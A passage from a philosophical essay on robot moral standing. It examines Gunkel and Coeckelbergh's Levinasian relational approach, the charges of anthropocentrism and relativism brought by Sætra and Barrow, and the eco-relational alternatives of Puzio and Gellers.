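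Gunkel could reply that the coat is an easy case because everyone agrees that a coat has no face. People disagree about what would settle the question for a robot, and some were once confident but wrong about animals. These are reasons to investigate further and allow for error, but they don't give the robot a face in the meantime. The reply also relies on knowledge at a point where Gunkel wanted to exclude it.

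### Putting another life first

In the 1986 interview Levinas gave a third reason, which he called his entire philosophy. He said that everything that exists persists in being, and that living things struggle to go on living. Something new appears with human beings, who can treat another's life as more important than their own. In the My Jewish Learning passage he says that my duty to respond to the other suspends my natural right to survive.

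An inability to put others first is not a reason to deny anyone a face. The ability to do so describes the person who responds, while having a face concerns who can call for a response. A newborn child puts nobody first, yet Levinas would not say that it has no face. He also holds that reciprocity is the other's own affair, so he can't make my obligation to the other depend on the other's capacity for sacrifice. Requiring that capacity would covertly make having a face depend on a property, and Gunkel would be right to object.

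A machine is far from the beings Levinas had in mind. A robot that rolls between a child and a falling shelf may save the child's life, but it gives nothing up unless it has some stake in its own survival. A dog that did the same would overcome a fear, or at least risk a life that matters to it.

### What artefacts are to people

Philosophers who first applied Levinas to computers asked what computers do to relations between people, not what anyone might owe a machine. In *Virtuality and Morality* (2001), Lucas Introna argued that electronic simulation shatters the closeness through which one person disturbs another. Richard Cohen, a Levinas scholar, had already opposed this kind of view in *Ethics and cybernetics* (2000). Drawing on Levinas, he argued that Introna's condemnation of information technology and Sherry Turkle's celebration of it as a way to live many virtual lives rest on the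 same mistaken interpretation of the technology. In this debate, the computer is a medium between a person and the other, as a telephone is.

In a 2014 essay on being touched by the otherness of things, Introna changed his approach and treated things as more than go-betweens. The Finnish philosopher Niklas Toivakainen replied to him and to Gunkel in 2016. Toivakainen agrees with them that Levinas leads away from any ethics that starts at a privileged centre and extends concern outwards, but he thinks both writers distort how people relate to artefacts.

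Toivakainen starts from the claim that people already live in ethical relations with other humans and with living animals before they adopt any theory. He mentions small farms, where owners often know their animals and are fond of them, which is one reason they mostly leave the slaughter to someone else. A pencil, by contrast, is a pencil through its part in human practices such as writing and drawing. This is a point about what Wittgenstein calls the "grammar" of the word, meaning what it makes sense to say about pencils, and Toivakainen does not conclude from it that a pencil is only a means. People can sensibly ask how a dog's life goes when nobody is around, but not how a pencil's life goes in a drawer.

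People may not talk about a robot that answers questions the way they talk about a pencil, and their ways of speaking could change as they live with such machines, so present usage can't settle the matter for good. But robots also differ from animals in a way that doesn't depend on usage. A dog's needs are its own even when people have shaped them. Breeders gave the bulldog its flat muzzle, and the bulldog still suffers when it can't breathe. A robot has whatever needs its designers chose to give it. They can make it ask for company every evening, or remove the request in the next update, and it is hard to see how either choice would be better or worse for the robot.

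Toivakainen also suspects the motive behind the search for a machine with a face. He calls it a fantasy of avoiding responsibility, which follows a "compensatory logic". His example is Paro, a robotic seal that care homes use to comfort elderly residents. The manager of one Japanese home explained that real animals would need looking after, which the home could not afford. Toivakainen remarks that most lonely residents have children or grandchildren, who must live with not looking after them. Paro makes this easier to bear. He also doubts the promise that cleaning robots will give families more time together, since families can clean together.

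In some cases, this is a persuasive explanation of why people might want a robot to have a face. It can't show that a robot has no face, because people sometimes hold true beliefs for self-serving reasons. Someone could also visit her grandmother every day and still hesitate to switch off an old robot.

### When another person needs help

Suppose the woman's old robot will stop for good unless she pays for a repair that costs as much as a week of home care for the neighbour with the broken hip. She can afford only one. If the robot is an other in Levinas's full sense, she has unlimited responsibility both to it and to the neighbour, who is now a third party.

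Like the nurse with one free bed, the woman has to ask what each stands to lose. The neighbour would lose a week's help and may fall again. For the robot, the woman has to ask whether being switched off is bad for it, which brings back the question about sentience that Gunkel set aside. If she finds no reason to think it loses anything, she gives the money to the neighbour.

Gunkel could accept this outcome, since a patient who loses the only bed still has a face, and the robot might too. But that patient could get the bed another time, when her need is greater. A robot with nothing to lose would give way to every human with any need, and there is always some human in need. Responsibility to the robot would be unlimited in name but would hardly ever affect what anyone does.

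The alternative is to give the robot's claim some weight even though nobody can say what it needs. The number of claims then becomes a serious problem, because a factory could make ten thousand robots in a month, each with a claim to be set against the neighbour's, and its owners would decide how many there are. In a fire, the woman might have to consider risking her life for the robot, because Levinas places the other's life above my own survival. For someone who finds this absurd, giving robots a smaller claim than humans may be sensible, but Levinas's account of the encounter has no smaller claims, and ranking claims requires some property to rank them by.

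Perpich separates ethics from justice, which may serve robots better. According to Cook, she holds that only another human being can disturb my contentment in the first place, but that the justice which follows can include non-humans. On this view a court could protect robots without anyone claiming that they have faces, though it would still need a reason to protect them.

Patrick Gamez raises a related difficulty in *A Friendly Critique of Levinasian Machine Ethics* (2022), from a position closer to Gunkel's. He favours a "normativity-first" ethics, which starts from what people ought to do and leaves the nature of things for later. He thinks that robots illustrate this ethics well, but that Gunkel's approach to it is misguided. Gamez argues that Gunkel's theory would have to become more Levinasian to succeed, and that this would have undesirable consequences under digital and surveillance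 capitalism, in which companies make money by recording and predicting what people do.

Suppose, for example, that the household robot asks the woman to sit and talk each evening, and its manufacturer records the conversations and sells what it learns from them. If the robot is an other, she must respond without first finding out what is asking. But she needs to know, because the request comes as much from the company as from the robot. If the company also charged a monthly fee to keep the robot running, her unlimited duty to the robot would give her a reason to pay, however high the fee.

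Levinas would let the woman appeal to law, since the company's other customers are third parties who also need protection. Law can forbid the recordings, but it can't easily free her from a duty that supposedly comes before any law. Gamez suggests that Levinasians might do better with an ethics of design, aimed at changing the forms of moral life that people share. Designers would then have to answer for the requests they program into their machines, and the woman would have less need to work out what she owes the machine.

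### How far the replies reach

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) say that Gunkel followed the example of Silvia Benso, Calarco and Derrida when he included robots and artificial intelligence in the category of the other. Not all of these three thinkers' arguments extend to robots.

Derrida's complaint concerns animals. In a 1997 lecture, later part of *The Animal That Therefore I Am*, he said that a philosophy of "the infinitely other who looks at me" ought to give special weight to the animal. He asked whether an animal is not "more other still" than a human being, whom I recognise as my brother. Atterton (2025), in *'Without Genus'*, objects that this makes otherness a matter of degree. Levinas's other is not other by comparison with me, as one species differs from another, so nothing can be more other than he is. Atterton is right, and his objection matters for machines too, because if distance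 from humans made something more other, a robot would outrank a dog and a gravel path would outrank both.

Atterton has a better argument of his own for opening the category. Levinas writes in *Totality and Infinity* that only man could be absolutely foreign to me. He also writes there that the stranger and I have no concept in common and belong to no common genus, or kind. If so, Atterton asks, how can "human" be a concept we share? Levinas gave a reply of sorts in a 1962 discussion, where he said that the concept of man has only an extension, human fraternity. That is, "man" picks out a set of beings without specifying what they have in common. But if the word doesn't describe its members, it gives us no reason to exclude anyone else, and Atterton concludes that we can't rule out in advance an other who is not human.

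Atterton does keep one condition, which is that the being he asks readers to imagine has an "inner life", or what Levinas calls psychism, even though it lacks the usual human traits. A dog can plausibly meet this condition, but for a robot the question is still whether it has an inner life at all. A philosopher could therefore accept all of Atterton's argument, which removes the species barrier, and still hold that no machine so far has a face.

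Cook thinks that Levinas's ethics does not need extending to include others who are not human, because *Totality and Infinity* already leaves room for them. He bases his argument on Levinas's account of time. For Levinas, left to myself, I anticipate what comes next from my own plans and needs. The other disturbs this by bringing a future that I could not have anticipated. Levinas's model is the relation between parent and child. The child carries on something of the parent's hopes and also refuses them, so the parent lives partly for a time that is not the parent's own. Cook infers that no feature the other shares with me, whether reason, language or suffering, could disturb me in this way, since I could absorb anything we had in common. He concludes that nobody can restrict "in advance or once and for all" what kind of other may disturb them.

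The conclusion is wide enough to include machines, but the argument for it gives little reason to include them. A robot can surprise its owner, but so can a pair of dice, and Cook describes more than surprise. The other has a precarious future that matters apart from my projects, and a parent who lives for the child lives for that future. The old robot's future is the replacement that arrives tomorrow, and as far as anyone can tell, this matters only to people. Someone might also ask whether having a future of one's own is itself a property. Cook would deny it, because I can't perceive such a future in the other now. But if I can't perceive it, I can't tell from the turn of a robot's head that the robot has one.

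In a note, Cook cites a 1988 interview in which Levinas said that the disruption of responsibility can come "from a bare arm sculpted by Rodin". This seems to bring his ethics closer to including artefacts, since he allows that dead material can place someone under an obligation. But the sculpture depicts a human arm, and the viewer is presumably moved by human vulnerability. Nobody takes the remark to mean that museums owe the bronze anything beyond good care. A robot might likewise remind people of the humans or animals it resembles, and the obligation would be to them.

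Benso is the only one of these writers whose argument plainly covers manufactured things. In *The Face of Things* (2000) she draws on Levinas's ethics, which leaves out things, and on Heidegger's description of things, which doesn't include an ethics. She asks for attention and tenderness towards things themselves, beyond their usefulness to people. She and Stauffer discuss this ethics in *An Interview with Silvia Benso*, where the topics include kitchen spoons and misfit toys.

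Benso's view is too broad to single robots out. Under it, the woman owes the robot the same attention as the spoons in her kitchen drawer, and a thing doesn't have to speak, suffer or turn its head to deserve that attention. She can still use things up or take them apart. If she switched off the old robot, cleaned it and passed its good parts on to a repair shop, she would have treated it as tenderly as Benso's ethics seems to require.

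## The charge that only the kind of anthropocentrism has changed

Sætra argues in a 2021 article that humans would still be at the centre even if Gunkel is right that Levinas had no good reason to limit the other to humans and that the woman at the switch may really be facing an other. His reason is that the robot's standing would come entirely from humans.

Sætra took up the question because of how the two sides of the robot rights debate talk about each other. Opponents such as Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk want researchers to attend to human welfare instead. Some supporters answer that the opponents are human chauvinists, and Sætra asks whether the supporters' own theory is any less anthropocentric. He doesn't ask whether the relational approach is true or useful, and he treats Coeckelbergh, Gunkel and a few others as one tradition, setting aside most of their differences. Gunkel edited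 Sætra's article for the journal and Coeckelbergh was one of its two reviewers, so both knew of the criticism before it was published.

### A relation with one side

Sætra objects that, on the relational approach, a robot's moral standing depends entirely on how humans perceive it, relate to it and treat it. He finds it hard to see how such a theory could be anything but anthropocentric.

He also doubts that "relation" is the right word. Care ethics starts from people's responsibilities to those they are close to. Writers on care ethics and on relational animal ethics look for something mutual, as when a dog comes to trust its owner and the owner grows fond of the dog. In the writing on robots, what happens in the robot seems not to matter. If the woman's robot had turned its head at random and she had mistaken the movement for an appeal, she would experience the relation in the same way.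 Sætra calls the theory's anthropocentrism "relatively extreme" for this reason.

A follower of Levinas could answer that the ethical relation is supposed to be one-sided, but for Levinas only the duties are one-sided. The relation begins with the other, who interrupts me, and Sætra objects that robots do not seem to begin it. The answer to his objection depends on whether the robot interrupted the woman or she interpreted a movement as an interruption. With present household robots, the second description is easier to defend.

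Sætra then uses Gunkel's own words against him. In *Robot Rights*, Gunkel had rejected Darling's proposal as "thoroughly anthropocentric" on the grounds that "what ultimately matters is how 'we' see things". Sætra acknowledges that Gunkel differs from Darling in wanting the other to be more than a mirror image of the person looking. But he argues that Gunkel still doesn't recognise the other for its own sake, since human experience of the other determines its value.

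This objection has become harder to answer since 2021. Towards the end of their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write of robots and artificial intelligence that "what ultimately matters is how we interact with these technologies and perceive them." This is very close to the sentence for which Gunkel criticised Darling. It includes what people do as well as what they see, but still nothing about the robot itself.

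### Past chauvinism but not past anthropocentrism

Sætra argues that Gunkel meant to leave anthropocentrism altogether but only moved from its ethical to its axiological form. Gunkel drops Levinas's ethical anthropocentrism by accepting others who are not human, so Sætra agrees that the relational approach gets past human chauvinism. But Sætra considers the approach axiologically anthropocentric because humans still determine, through their perceptions and relations, what everything else is worth.

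Sætra calls the result "neo-anthropocentrism" to distinguish it from the older axiological kind, whose proponents said openly that things have value because they serve human needs. Relational theorists reject such reasons and recommend their approach as a cure for anthropocentrism. They also differ from the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, who held that living things have a worth of their own whatever anyone thinks of them. Næss's deep ecology gives a tick the same right to flourish as a human being, although ticks do little for people and hardly anyone likes them. A relational theorist would have to start from how people relate to ticks.

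Sætra summarised axiological anthropocentrism as "For us, by us", and only "by us" applies to Gunkel. The woman who spares her robot because it seemed to speak to her may gain nothing by sparing it. Sætra accepts this when he says that relational theorists no longer appeal to usefulness to humans. His charge is therefore milder than Gunkel's complaint about Darling's Kantian reason for protecting robots, which is that people thereby look after their own characters. Sætra also does not think that anthropocentrism is always a fault, and he suggests that relational theorists might do better to defend a weak form of it openly.

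### One Paro or all of them

Sætra asks whether standing depends on the relations people actually have or on those they could have. If actual relations count, someone who has developed a rapport with one Paro, a robotic seal, has responsibilities to that Paro but not to any other. If possible relations count, every Paro deserves consideration, because humans can bond with Paros. Sætra thinks the second answer brings back the properties approach, since all Paros, including those nobody has met, share only the way they are made.

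A care home might buy two identical robot seals. The residents adopt one, and the other stays in its crate in the storeroom. A new cleaner has no relationship with either seal. If only actual relations count, her only reason to handle even the adopted seal gently is her duty to the residents not to upset them. If possible relations count, the seal in the crate matters as much as the adopted one, and so does every seal in the manufacturer's warehouse.

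Gunkel could object that Sætra has left out the encounter. Levinas's other can be a stranger, so the obligation can't come from a rapport built over months. If the cleaner opened the crate and the seal raised its head, it might address her immediately. This is a good reply to the first half of Sætra's question, and it is closer to Levinas than Coeckelbergh's picture of relations that grow over time. But it doesn't help with the seal while the crate is shut. Either that seal already has a claim, which must come from something about the seal, or it has no claim until someone lifts the lid, in which case its claim depends on a human being.

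### Judge and jury

Nicholas Barrow reaches a similar conclusion using Gunkel's legal vocabulary. In *The Machine Question*, Gunkel complained that humans write the criteria for being a person and then act as "both judge and jury" on who meets them. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, replies that Gunkel has given up only the power to write the criteria. A relationist, Barrow's term for anyone who holds the relational approach, fixes no criteria in advance and considers each case as it comes. But she is still the one who has the encounter and judges whether the relationship is of the right kind. She often controls the relationship too, because she decides whether the robot enters her home.

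In a later version of the paper, Barrow writes that the difficulty for Gunkel is that the relationist is "necessarily human", rather than who the other can be. He limits this to European versions of the approach and leaves aside those that draw on the African idea of ubuntu. Ignas Kalpokas makes much the same point in a review of *Robot Rights* on an LSE blog. He agrees that Gunkel no longer requires the other to have nearly human traits, but notes that Gunkel still requires a human subject to experience the other.

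Taken literally, this is only perspectival anthropocentrism, which every view shares. Barrow himself says that humans do the judging on the properties approach too.

A critic who singles out the relational approach has to say how the relationist's response differs from a biologist's test for pain in crabs. Torrance (2014) describes a difference that would meet this requirement. Realists think that questions about consciousness and moral status have objective answers. Social relationists, among whom he counts Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, think that social conditions alone determine the answers, so calling something a moral patient always involves an implicit relation to the people who call it one. The biologist can be wrong about the crab because its pain doesn't depend on her findings. If Torrance describes relationists correctly, their view leaves no facts outside human social life for them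 to be wrong about.

Barrow also concludes that Gunkel gives humans preferential treatment over other beings, which goes further than anything in Sætra. The judge and jury argument doesn't support that conclusion. Citizens on a jury can find in favour of a foreigner, and a human with sole power to judge a robot's claim might still put the robot first. Barrow shows that humans hold the power to judge, but not that they use it in their own favour, so Sætra's more cautious verdict is better supported.

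### Coeckelbergh's review

Barrow quotes the charge from Coeckelbergh, who made it years before he and Gunkel wrote their joint chapter. In *David J. Gunkel*, a review of *The Machine Question*, Coeckelbergh (2012) noticed that Gunkel criticises humans for deciding who belongs to the moral community, then writes that "we, and we alone" are responsible for deciding whom to include. He concluded that Gunkel's view was "anthropocentric" in Gunkel's own sense, and that it risked reproducing the power structure Gunkel wanted to escape.

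Coeckelbergh objected above all to the assumption that humans are in control. In his view, how people relate to other beings depends on language, social life and technology, and moral status grows out of these without anyone directing it. For example, nobody decided that dogs would be companions and pigs would be food. He recommended a more relational approach as the remedy. Sætra and Barrow therefore make a charge against the relational approach that Coeckelbergh first made in support of it.

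Coeckelbergh's remedy removes the control but leaves the dependence on humans. Similarly, English speakers never decided what the word "girl" should mean (it once meant a child of either sex), and none of them can change its meaning alone, yet the word has its meaning only because of them. Coeckelbergh (2013) acknowledges this dependence in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, saying that it is humans who ascribe moral status and that a thing's status is therefore not independent of human subjectivity.

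Coeckelbergh had even accepted the label himself. Near the end of the review, he says that machine ethics is anthropocentric in a relational sense, because whether machines ever show a face depends on what people do to them, "whether it is dancing or fighting". He adds that people can still extend moral consideration to machines, and that this seems to require such interactions with them.

This admission may be fairly harmless. Coeckelbergh suggests in the review that a machine's face can appear only when people see how the machine is vulnerable and what violence someone could do to it. People may need to live with dogs before they notice what hurts a dog, but the dogs were vulnerable before anyone noticed. If the same is true of machines, human relations are only the means by which people discover that machines are vulnerable. But in the 2013 article Coeckelbergh says that what matters morally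 is how the entity appears, which leaves little room for a vulnerability that has not yet appeared to anyone.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's 2025 chapter also keeps the language of decision that he disliked. They say that moral status depends on how the other stands in relation to us and on "how we decide to respond". For Levinas, I can decide how to answer the other, but not whether the other has a claim on me. If the claim depended on the response, someone who never responded to anyone would never wrong anyone.

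### A volleyball, a blanket and Boomer

People respond differently to the same thing, which is a problem for any theory that derives moral standing from their responses. Sætra begins his third objection with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that may lack them. People credit robots, computers and dolls with purposes and intentions. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island treats a volleyball as a companion. A child may be just as attached to a security blanket.

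If feeling that one has a relationship is enough, the ball and the blanket have moral standing. If not, someone has to set criteria for which relationships count, which relational theorists had hoped to avoid. Sætra concludes that their approach gives no universal results, and that moral standing becomes a political question about who gets to decide.

Calarco, who was willing to consider whether fingernails have moral claims, might not object to including the volleyball. The blanket is a more awkward case because there is an obvious alternative account of it. A father who burns the blanket to toughen up his son wrongs his son, and we needn't suppose that he also wrongs the blanket. Tollon and Naidoo, whom Barrow cites, say something similar about books. They love books and treat them with respect, but they don't infer that books have moral status. A relational theorist who thinks robots are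 different has to explain why. If she answers that a robot turns its head and replies when spoken to, she is pointing to properties of the robot, which is the subject of Sætra's second objection.

Barrow's example is Boomer, a military robot whose soldiers gave it two medals and a funeral. He uses the story first in Gunkel's defence. Birhane and van Dijk claim that when people treat a machine well, even an espresso machine they love, they are acknowledging the human work that went into it. Barrow says a relationist can reply that the many other robots of Boomer's model would not have received the same treatment, so the soldiers honoured Boomer because of their relationship with it.

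On Barrow's reading, the relational approach gives someone who never served with Boomer no reason to see it as more than one machine among many just like it. He draws on a survey of theories of moral status by Jaworska and Tannenbaum, who object that a relational theory explains only why particular people have reasons to treat a being well, whereas an account of moral status should give such reasons to everyone. A mother has special duties to her daughter, but moral status is supposed to explain why even a stranger must not hurt the girl.

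Barrow asks how a relationist could condemn someone who mistreats a family's robot but has no relation to the robot or the family. His example is Jibo, which its makers advertised as something between a thing and a family member. The culprit may owe the family an apology, but that duty is to the family, not to Jibo. Gunkel could say that the culprit faces Jibo as soon as he walks into the room. But if the culprit feels no claim on him, Gunkel has to say whether there was a claim that the culprit missed.

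Other philosophers have turned this difficulty into a general charge of relativism. In passages that Barrow quotes, Kęstutis Mosakas warns that without guiding principles people get "bogged down in a sea of relative judgements", and Vincent Müller observes that "anything goes". Barrow himself says that the relational approach collapses into an extreme relativism on which no moral judgement is objectively true. He draws this conclusion too quickly. Parents owe more to their own children than to other people's, so what they owe a child depends on their relationship to that child, yet it may still be objectively true that they owe it.

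The charge is stronger when two people disagree about the same robot. Suppose the woman's brother has shared the house with her and the robot for the same three years, has never felt that it addressed him, and wants to sell it for parts. A relationist could say without contradiction that she owes it something and he doesn't. But the siblings have to make a single decision about the robot, and this answer doesn't help them make it. With the properties approach, they would at least know what they need to find out, even if they never manage to.

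### Standing as a social fact

Gunkel first replied to the charge of relativism in 2018. According to Barrow, he pointed out that physicists use the word "relative" without meaning anything bad by it, and he called his own view ethical pluralism, a middle way between extreme relativism and moral absolutism. Mosakas complained that Gunkel offered little more than quotations in support. Barrow adds that pluralists normally accept several basic values, whereas Gunkel accepts no standard prior to the encounter. He can't rank people's responses without naming a standard, and naming one would give him a criterion after all.

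In 2025, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh took from the philosopher Charles Ess the idea that cultures can share norms and still interpret and apply them differently. They also quoted the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott, who argued in 1967 that relativism means people have to establish their standards cooperatively and keep renewing them, not that society has no standards.

Their most useful reply comes from Coeckelbergh's work on language. He argues that people both report moral status and help to create it by declaring it, much as a registrar marries two people by pronouncing them married. Once a community accepts the declaration, the status becomes a social fact that no individual can change at will, just as a shopper who despises banknotes can't make them worthless. He adds that only some statements about moral status make sense within a given linguistic community, which further limits what people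 can say and do.

This deals well with the volleyball, because the castaway has no community on his island and so his feelings for the ball can't establish a social fact. It might also help the woman against her brother, if they live in a society that has come to treat household robots as companions. Boomer is a harder case, because the soldiers who held the funeral belonged to an army that may have regarded the robot as equipment. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't say which community's view should count when two overlap.

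A community can also agree and be wrong. In a slave-owning society, it was a social fact that slaves were property. The free people who walked past Levinas's forestry unit seem to have shared a view of the prisoners, and a dog was the only outsider in his story who clearly disagreed. If moral standing is a social fact, it is hard to say what those people got wrong.

Coeckelbergh wants to be able to criticise how people ascribe moral standing. In *Towards a social-relational approach* (2010), he writes that we "can and must critically evaluate" differences within and between societies. The 2013 article allows a "plurality of truths" about a thing's standing, but Coeckelbergh insists that some ascriptions are better than others and that people should compare them with particular entities and situations in view. The 2025 chapter likewise claims that the approach lets people criticise oppressive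 forms of exclusion.

One way to do so would be to appeal to norms a society already has. A Christian opponent of slavery could remind slave owners that they believed all souls to be equal before God. So a relational theorist can explain how a minority might argue against a social fact and eventually change it. But slavery was wrong because of what it did to the slaves, and it would have been just as wrong in a society whose members had no such belief.

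The reply also makes Sætra's charge harder to answer. Humans establish the standards together, declare moral status in human language and decide which declarations make sense. Coeckelbergh's appeal to social facts means that the robot depends on many people rather than on the whims of one. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their approach replaces one-way imposition with "mutual recognition", but the robot does no recognising in their account of how status comes about. They could add that a community must answer to something in the other. Standing would then no longer depend on the community alone, and they would have to say what that something is.

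Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't answer the charge of anthropocentrism directly. They discuss relativism and the return of properties as two of the most common criticisms of their approach, and they cite Sætra only under the second. They list freedom from anthropocentric bias among the approach's strengths, because the approach can include animals, ecosystems and machines, and because "Humans need not be the moral reference point." This answers the charge of ethical anthropocentrism, but Sætra had already cleared them of that. On who determines moral standing, they write in the same chapter that such standing depends on human subjectivity "in important ways".

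## Two other answers: wider relations, or an admitted human-centred ethics

If a robot's standing depends on how humans respond to it, a philosopher who dislikes that result can look for relations that don't begin with a human response, or decide that human-centred ethics is not a problem. Anna Puzio, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, takes the first approach. Bryson, Birhane and van Dijk had taken versions of the second before Sætra published his criticism, and environmental philosophers had worked out another version.

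### Relations that come first

Puzio proposed an "eco-relational approach" in 2024, in which "eco" stands for the whole house where people live, including its animals and robots. In *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, Puzio (2024) complains that robot ethicists picture humans and robots as separate entities that only later form relationships. They think about relations when someone befriends a robot or falls in love with one, after they have already settled what a human being is. She calls Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's approach only modestly relational. Their 2025 chapter gives her some support, since they write that whatever people encounter is "first and foremost experienced in relationship to us".

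People need bacteria, insects, food and plants to live. Puzio (2024), in *Towards an Eco-Relational Approach*, argues that such things help make people what they are, just as other people do, and that nobody has ever been a "pure human". Gunkel allows for new others who face the human being, but Puzio denies that there is a human being, complete before any relations with the rest of the world, who could be at the centre.

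Her approach changes what autonomy, agency and responsibility mean. Robot ethicists often tie these concepts to consciousness, sentience and intelligence, which they attribute only to humans and describe as independent of bodies and surroundings. Puzio ties them back to bodies, contexts and actions, which leads her to concepts such as "hybrid actions" and "non-human agency". When the household robot reminds the woman about her pills, Puzio would presumably say that the two of them act together, whereas most people would say that the woman takes the pills and the robot helps. The woman's independence at home consists partly of such arrangements, so it makes little sense to measure her autonomy by what she could do alone.

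That is a sensible account of autonomy, but it is riskier when applied to responsibility. Suppose a faulty update makes the robot skip a pill and the woman falls ill. The robot, its software, her trust in it and the company's haste all contributed. Listing the contributors doesn't settle who has to answer for the harm, and a company could use the concept to share the blame with its product. Puzio asks how people can "act responsibly despite all these disruptions" and leaves the answer to later research.

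She draws on environmental ethics and on non-Western traditions, which she thinks robot ethics neglects. Environmental philosophers are used to asking what people owe to things that are nothing like them. The traditions she uses include Japanese techno-animism, which treats machines as in some way animate, and sub-Saharan African thought, including Ubuntu, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Techno-animism includes machines directly, but the Ubuntu saying mentions only persons, so extending it to machines requires a further argument. Birhane, who opposes robot rights, used the same saying in the title of a 2017 essay against Descartes.

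Puzio cites Levinas, but her approach does not fit easily with his. Levinas's other obliges me because it is separate from me and I can't absorb it. If the robot helps to make the woman who she is, it seems to belong to what Levinas calls the same. Puzio does not want to erase every difference, and she insists that humans and non-humans each have their "own way of being". But then someone has to say what a robot's way of being is, which looks like a question about the robot's properties.

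### Gellers, Jecker and the word "us"

Joshua Gellers, who has written a book on rights for robots, argues in *Not Ecological Enough* (2024) that Puzio does not go far enough. He wants to include machines in the moral universe through their place in the larger environment and their importance to it. He objects that Puzio revises single concepts when she should start from a whole ethical system. According to Puzio's reply, he suggests deep ecology, care ethics or new materialism, a family of theories that treat matter as active. He also thinks that she passes over disagreements within Ubuntu and environmental ethics.

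Puzio answers, fairly, that she wanted to criticise robot ethics from within, without importing another theory's assumptions. She adds that no tradition, including Western philosophy, has a single view, but a writer who cites Ubuntu in support of her view still has to say which version supports it. In March 2026 Maaike van der Horst and Puzio published an article on sex robots that draws on new materialism, one of Gellers's suggestions. Robophilosophy's *Queering Sex Robots* (2026) reports a published objection that the article neglects earlier work. The objection does not concern the moral standing of robots.

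Gellers's most interesting point is that the "us" in Coeckelbergh's 2010 phrase "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" already includes the non-human world. Critics such as Sætra assume it means human beings. If Gellers is right, humans are not the only ones whose perceptions count, and the charge of axiological anthropocentrism is much weaker. Puzio finds the idea interesting but vague, and asks how it would work.

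Suppose the woman has a dog that sleeps against the robot for warmth and whines when it goes away for repair. The robot now appears to someone who isn't human, and if that counts, its standing no longer depends on people alone. But the dog also barks at the vacuum cleaner, and nobody would conclude that the vacuum cleaner matters less. A human has to decide which of the dog's reactions are morally relevant. Puzio has a related doubt. She thinks it is unproductive to impose human ideas of properties on animals. In Barrow's terms, Gellers has added members to the jury, but the robot isn't one of them, and its standing still depends on how it appears to others.

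Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, thought Puzio had gone too far, because if humans and non-humans help to constitute each other, the result is "a jumble". She appealed to pre-reflexive consciousness, the bare awareness of having an experience before one thinks about it. Puzio considers it highly speculative to assume that such awareness arises independently of others, because humans have always lived in relation to other people and to their surroundings. But how a capacity arises doesn't determine whose it is. A child might never have become conscious without her parents, but her toothache is still hers. If a robot had anything like a toothache, that would matter to the robot, but its connections with people don't give it one.

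Jecker also suggested keeping such analyses apart from practical ethics and law. Puzio wants to connect them, and she points to legal scholars who already question the division between persons and things. Bernet Kempers observes that a growing number of European jurisdictions treat animals as more than things. Pietrzykowski proposes a category of "non-personal subjects of law", and Mamak argues that criminal law should protect relationships with robots. But Puzio concedes in a footnote that most of these approaches remain anthropocentric and that many rely on properties such as sentience, so they support her less than her main text suggests.

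In 2025 Gunkel and Coeckelbergh grouped Puzio's phrase "not relational enough" with Safdari and Sætra's complaint that relational theorists bring properties back in. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh replied about the role of properties but largely did not answer Puzio's main complaint, that they start with a human and a robot who are already separate. But they share Puzio's interest in other traditions. Coeckelbergh has explored what it would mean to create a robot embedded in Ubuntu culture, and Gunkel has drawn on indigenous traditions that emphasise kinship with machines.

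### What to do with one old robot

The woman still has to decide about the switch. Puzio admits that on some understandings anything counts as a relationship, so philosophers have to work out which ones are valuable. But Puzio doesn't rank the woman's relationships to her robot, the company that made it, the miners who dug up the metal for its motors and whoever lives near the dump where it may end up.

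The clearest advice to draw from her approach is ecological. She agrees with Gellers that robot ethics should be ecologically sound, and she worries about the harm technologies do to the environment. If building a new robot does more damage than repairing the old one, the woman should cancel her order. But this reason concerns the land and the creatures near the mine, so it would be just as good a reason to keep an old washing machine, or a robot that had never turned its head.

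Gellers's proposal has a similar result. If robots matter because they are important to the larger environment, a robot that guards a coral reef matters more than one that carries laundry. But the reef robot would matter for the sake of the reef, much as Kant's dog mattered for the sake of people. Gellers might say that a part of an ecosystem can also matter for itself, as deep ecologists say of ticks. He would then need a reason to extend that claim to a machine, and the robot's usefulness to the reef is not enough.

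### A human standpoint without chauvinism

Environmental philosophers have argued for decades about whether nature has value apart from people or gets it from them. Weak anthropocentrists hold that humans do the valuing but don't have to do it selfishly. The American philosopher Bryan Norton held that people can use a considered view of the world to correct the wants they happen to have. Eugene Hargrove took up Norton's basic ideas and, according to Morito, gave them further grounding. In Hargrove's version, people can value a thing for its own sake, as they value a painting, even though its value comes from them. *Weak Anthropocentrism's Future* recommends his version for newer fields too, including the philosophy of technology.

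This position is attractive in the case of the household robot. The woman could keep the old machine in the hall because she values it for itself, without having to believe that it ever addressed her. She would be open about where its value came from, which is roughly what Sætra wanted from relational theorists.

Hayward (1997) argues in *Anthropocentrism* that anthropocentrism can be a mistake about what the world is like, such as the belief that the sun circles the Earth, but that treating it as an ethical mistake leads to confusion. He thinks critics are really objecting to speciesism, which is favouring humans merely because they are human, and human chauvinism, which is choosing standards that humans are bound to meet best. Gunkel is guilty of neither, so on Hayward's account the anthropocentrism that Sætra finds in him may not be a fault.

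Hayward also notes the paradox that the clearest cases of overcoming anthropocentrism involve detached, objective knowledge, which many ecological critics regard as typically anthropocentric. Astronomers learned through observation and calculation that the Earth is not at the centre, and they did not need a relationship with the planets to do so. This should worry relational theorists who distrust inquiry into what things are. Such inquiry can also help animals that hardly anyone feels close to, for example when a biologist tests whether crabs feel pain.

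Followers of Levinas have a good reply to Hargrove, though, because people can withdraw a value that they have conferred. The woman may tire of her robot, and her brother never valued it. If the robot itself had a claim on them, it would keep that claim even if neither of them cared about it. McShane (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of ‘Love’*, argues against Norton that the problems she raises for anthropocentrism affect both its weak and strong forms. Love illustrates one of these problems, because people who love a friend don't usually think that the friend matters only because they love him. The Levinasian reply shows what weak anthropocentrists give up, but it helps the robot only if the robot already has a claim.

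### Bryson's duty for builders

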